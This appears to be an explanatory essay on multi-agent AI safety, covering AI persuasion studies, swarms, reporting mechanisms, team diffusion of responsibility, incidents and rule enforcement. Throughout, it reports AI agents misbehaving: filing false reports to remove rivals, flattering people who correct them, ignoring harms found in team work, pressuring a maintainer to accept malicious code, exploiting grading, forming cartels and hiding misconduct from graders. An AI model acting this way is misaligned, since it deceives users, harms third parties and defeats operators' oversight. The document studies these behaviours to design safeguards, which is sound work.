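Language models can change the views of people who agree to talk to them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age and political leaning. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties when it had these facts, and about as persuasive as they were when it didn't.

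*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of what makes a model persuasive. It used 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their prompts increased it by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The made-up endorsements in the Village's emails resemble this pattern.

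A model may also start persuading when the user only wants an error fixed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. An operator who corrects an agent could face the same response, and the agent would also be defending its own task.

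The participants in these experiments had agreed to pay attention, but an agent writing to a stranger must first get its message read. Most of the Village's emails never arrived, and Tenner spent much of its time on websites that blocked its access. MJ Rathbun avoided this problem by publishing its attack where people could find and share it.

Changing a political opinion is also different from getting an operator to grant access. In a more relevant experiment, staff would approve or deny requests from agents, with some requests made by one agent and others supported by several. People often go along with a unanimous group, so several agents might get a request approved that would be denied if it came from only one, even if they all run on the same model.

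*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) warns that coordinated groups of AI-run accounts could threaten democratic processes, for example by making an opinion seem more widely shared than it is. The paper places these swarms in a long history of propaganda that includes the Soviet claim that AIDS was an American bioweapon. In a swarm campaign, people choose the message and the target, and the agents carry it out. The paper is a policy brief, so it can't show how many people a swarm would convince. Agents with a goal of their own could use the same methods, but there is no documented case of a community of agents doing so.

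Many messages can also come from very few agents. Tekofsky found that the Village's Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small agent blogging site with 37 writers. The number of comments supporting an idea there would mostly have reflected Opus's activity, not how many agents supported it.

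## Designing rules and enforcement for agent communities

To enforce a rule in an agent community, someone has to detect a possible breach, decide whether it broke the rule, and apply a penalty. Members may miss breaches or invent them. One agent wrote nearly all the comments on ClawPrint, and if the site had removed every writer that drew enough complaints, that agent could have had anyone removed. Designers have to expect this kind of abuse. Whoever decides may also be wrong or biased, as when voters approved an expulsion that the ballot's preview didn't show. The penalty may not work either. Fines often failed to raise contributions in public goods games, and agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

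### Reporting rivals to get rid of them

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied reporting systems in three competitive games of 15 rounds:

- In a marketing game, each agent advertises a product. In every round, 64 simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In a chatbot game, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
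- In a fishery, up to 20 agents take fish from a lake whose stock regrows.

The agents had to follow rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. They could report each other, giving a reason. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed the reported agent for the rest of the game.

Half of the agents in each game were bad actors. The researchers created some of them by giving a Qwen3 model extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing or reporting. The good agents in those games had extra training on good advice and secure code. The researchers prompted other bad actors to win at all costs, and in some versions added a hint to misuse the reports.

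The agents trained on bad advice and code broke the rules more often than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot games, they also filed many more false reports, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One agent said it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the fishery, though, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this difference is strategic. A rival advertiser takes votes whether or not it is honest, but an agent that overfishes shrinks the stock for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offender.

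The claim that nobody told these agents to abuse the reports holds best for the marketing game. In the chatbot game, a note in the prompt asked agents to think about improving their standing and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule, which may have suggested reporting opponents as a way to gain standing. But the good agents saw the same note, so it can't explain why the bad ones filed more false reports.

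Some of the "false" reports may have been right. The researchers counted a report as false if an automated judge hadn't flagged its target, and that judge missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a more expensive judge found. The main pattern also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

### What a false report earns

Suppose 16 marketing agents share the 64 votes equally, so each gets four per round, and ten rounds remain. Agent A reports agent B, which has broken no rule.

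If every report removes its target, B loses 40 votes. The 15 remaining agents get 64/15 ≈ 4.27 votes each per round, so A gains about 2.7 votes over the ten rounds. The other 14 gain just as much without doing anything. A gains far more if A and B sell similar products, up to 40 votes if all of B's votes go to A.

Checking reports offers limited protection against false ones if agents can keep filing them without penalty. Suppose the checker upholds one false report in five, and a single upheld report removes the accused agent. If agent A's report against agent B is rejected, A can report B again in the next round. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that B is removed within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

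Now suppose that A is removed when its report fails. A stands to lose its own 40 votes, so the report pays only if

q × gain > (1 − q) × 40,

where q is the chance that the checker upholds it. With a gain of 2.7 votes, q must be above 15/16, or about 94%. With a gain of 40, it must be above 50%. At one in five, neither report is worth filing.

The same calculation discourages honest agents. Even if B had broken a rule, an agent that cared only about votes would need to be 94% sure that the checker would agree. It would bear all the risk but share the benefit with 14 others. This is the same second-order free-rider problem that makes agents reluctant to punish when punishing leaves them worse off.

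### Weighing reports by the accuser's record

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Their score compares the share of violators removed with the share of rule-abiding agents removed over the course of a game. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The three single-game columns show results with bad actors produced by extra training, and the last column covers all 12 combinations of game and bad actor.

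| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest score in 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The target is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the accuser is out if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | The accuser's record decides how much the report counts | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
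| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report costs more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

In RepVote and EscRepVote, each agent has a reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + c)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker upheld, and c is the total penalty for those it rejected. In RepVote, each rejected report adds 1 to c. In EscRepVote, the first adds 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. The checker looks at a target only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. A new agent starts at exactly 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check.

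After one false report, agent A drops to 1/2 in RepVote and 1/3 in EscRepVote. Its next report no longer triggers a check unless there is another report against the same target. A needs two valid reports in RepVote, or six in EscRepVote, to get back to 2/3. After two false reports, it needs four in RepVote or 18 in EscRepVote.

An abuser can hide false reports among valid ones. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones in RepVote without falling below its starting reputation, but only nine in EscRepVote.

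Backfire did best in all three games when prompts openly told the bad actors to misuse the reports, because those agents soon got themselves removed. But it removes good agents that make an honest mistake or that the small checker misjudges, and in one chatbot setting it did worse than chance. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a failed report, and it came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It is the better choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

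The scores measure which agents were removed, not how many deceptive posts reached users, so they don't show how much harm the mechanisms prevented. A mechanism that removes very few agents can still score well if most of them are violators. Backfire and EscRepVote are easier to compare in the marketing game with aggressively prompted agents, where both had removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire had removed roughly twice the share of rule-abiding agents.

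EscRepVote would also be unfair to honest agents in a community that lasted much longer than 15 rounds. By its formula, an agent whose reports fail 5% of the time has a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000, so the most diligent reporters would end up with the least influence. Letting old failures expire would fix this, but it would also let an abuser recover its reputation by waiting.

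An agent can also escape a bad record by returning under a new account, because every newcomer starts at 2/3. The experiments had a fixed set of agents, but owners on Moltbook could easily register more. Ye and Steinhardt list changing populations as future work, along with milder penalties such as temporary suspension, which would do less harm when a decision is wrong.

### Teams in which nobody checks

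A reporting system can't help if no agent looks for problems, and none did in some teams whose members had no reason to harm each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, at most half of the 28 with sepsis. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

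Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In the other programming task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how its model behaves alone, or from how a team running on the same model behaved on a different task.

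The researchers then tried several set-ups to close the gap. The table shows how much each one improved on the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Set-up | Sepsis (percentage points) | Recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
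| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document set out the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably. The lead alone barely helped the recommender, and the document alone helped modestly and unevenly.

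Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems and could delay a colleague's work. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably close the gap either. The contrast with the lead agent is striking because the coders had similar instructions, and the main difference was whether one agent or all of them had the job.

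Srinivasan and colleagues explain the gap as diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some agents that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or said someone else should deal with it.

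These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the recommender task. Even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since the researchers randomly assigned the team set-ups but only observed the behaviours. The document seems to work differently. It barely changed how often agents tested the program and probably just made their decisions more cautious.

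With Mythos Preview, teams that had both a lead and a document scored about 25 points higher on safety than a single agent with no special instructions. But a higher safety score doesn't always mean a better decision. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at four times the intended cost. In the recommender test, no full list of 50 articles could meet the 5% limit on false ones, because the test set held only 45 accurate articles and at least five on any full list had to be false.

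The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. All five models come from Anthropic, so it is unclear whether a lead helps as much with other companies' models.

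### Lessons from recent incidents

Nobody in these teams was trying to misbehave, unlike in several real incidents. Anderson draws conclusions from three of them in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. One is the attack on Hugging Face. In another, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code during a security test. In the third, hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

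Anderson argues that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe group. The espionage case supports this well, because each task looked acceptable by itself. The Hugging Face case is less clear. Anderson concedes that the agents who found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misbehaviour without starting it.

Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, offers a simpler explanation of that attack: the agents ran without their usual guardrails, believed whatever other agents told them, and exploited the grading. OpenAI found that attacks on systems outside the task were more than 100 times rarer with its normal production set-up, which is a good reason not to treat the incident as typical of deployed agents. Krishnan's explanation doesn't refute Anderson, however, because believing whatever other agents say is a weakness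 that only matters in a group.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together, so Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. Copies can make the same mistake without communicating. Anthropic found, for example, that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. The recommendation therefore makes sense even if the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to stop, as one study found. Anderson suspects, however, that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

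The prediction that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals is the weakest lesson. The reasoning is that an agent with a bigger goal needs more help and so recruits more. But the agents on OpenAI's board stuck to getting their test answers, and Anderson accepts that the evidence is mixed.

Anderson's last lesson is that training agents to cooperate may encourage collusion, while training them to resist exploitation may encourage conflict. Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a business simulation after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents. These behaviours disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out the training that had caused them. *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) suggests that agents trained together could shape each other's training by helping or hindering one another,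 but describes this proposal as conceptual and speculative.

Anderson also warns that adding another model as a grader won't solve these problems, because if misconduct earns a reward, agents learn to hide it from the grader. This argument is mainly about training. A monitor whose verdicts never feed back into training puts much less pressure on agents to hide misconduct, although Anderson thinks some pressure could remain.

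### Who should enforce the rules

Operators can leave enforcement to the members, appoint an agent to do it, or use human moderators. No study covered here compares all three on the same task, so the following table is a judgement based on separate experiments and cases.

| | Peers | An appointed agent | Human moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast, but only if a member looks and speaks up | Fast, and able to check work before release | Slow compared with agents |
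| Cost | Low for the operator, but members bear the risk of reporting | One more agent and its checks | Highest per decision |
| Likely errors | False reports, silence and shared blind spots | The same mistakes as the members if it runs on their model | Missed cases when there are many, and misjudged warnings |
| Capture | Cliques, duplicate accounts and well-connected members | Whoever writes its instructions, or an agent that won't give up the job | Misleading accounts from agents, and the moderators' own interests |

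Human moderators are most useful when decisions are few and mistakes are hard to undo. The AI Village's operators can read each message before an agent contacts a stranger. Human moderators couldn't have stepped in during the 40 seconds that one agent on OpenAI's board allowed for a veto. People also make mistakes even when they have time, as when OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test after a security alert.

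An appointed agent needs real authority. Anthropic named one agent "CEO" in some of the groups it asked to build a computer game, but this made little difference to the results. By contrast, the safety lead in the sepsis task could change any file itself. When 45 agents searched for software flaws, Anthropic had them review each other's findings and used a separate arbiter to decide which were new and valid. The same division seems sensible for handling rule-breaking, because members see more than one agent can, but a member's report alone shouldn't be enough to remove another agent.

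The choice also depends on who has power over the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share a space under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority.

A single organisation has the most options. I would have members report to an appointed agent that runs on a different model from theirs, let that agent pause work immediately, and leave permanent expulsion to a person who hears the accused agent's side. Organisations that share a space could use the same arrangement, but they would first have to agree on who runs the appointed agent, because the operator could favour its own agents.

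Nobody can appoint an enforcer for the whole open internet. An agent that one site expels can join another, or come back under a new name. Reputation could help if it followed an agent from site to site, which would require a shared way to identify agents or their owners. Without one, a site can do little more than bar agents from contributing, as Matplotlib did.
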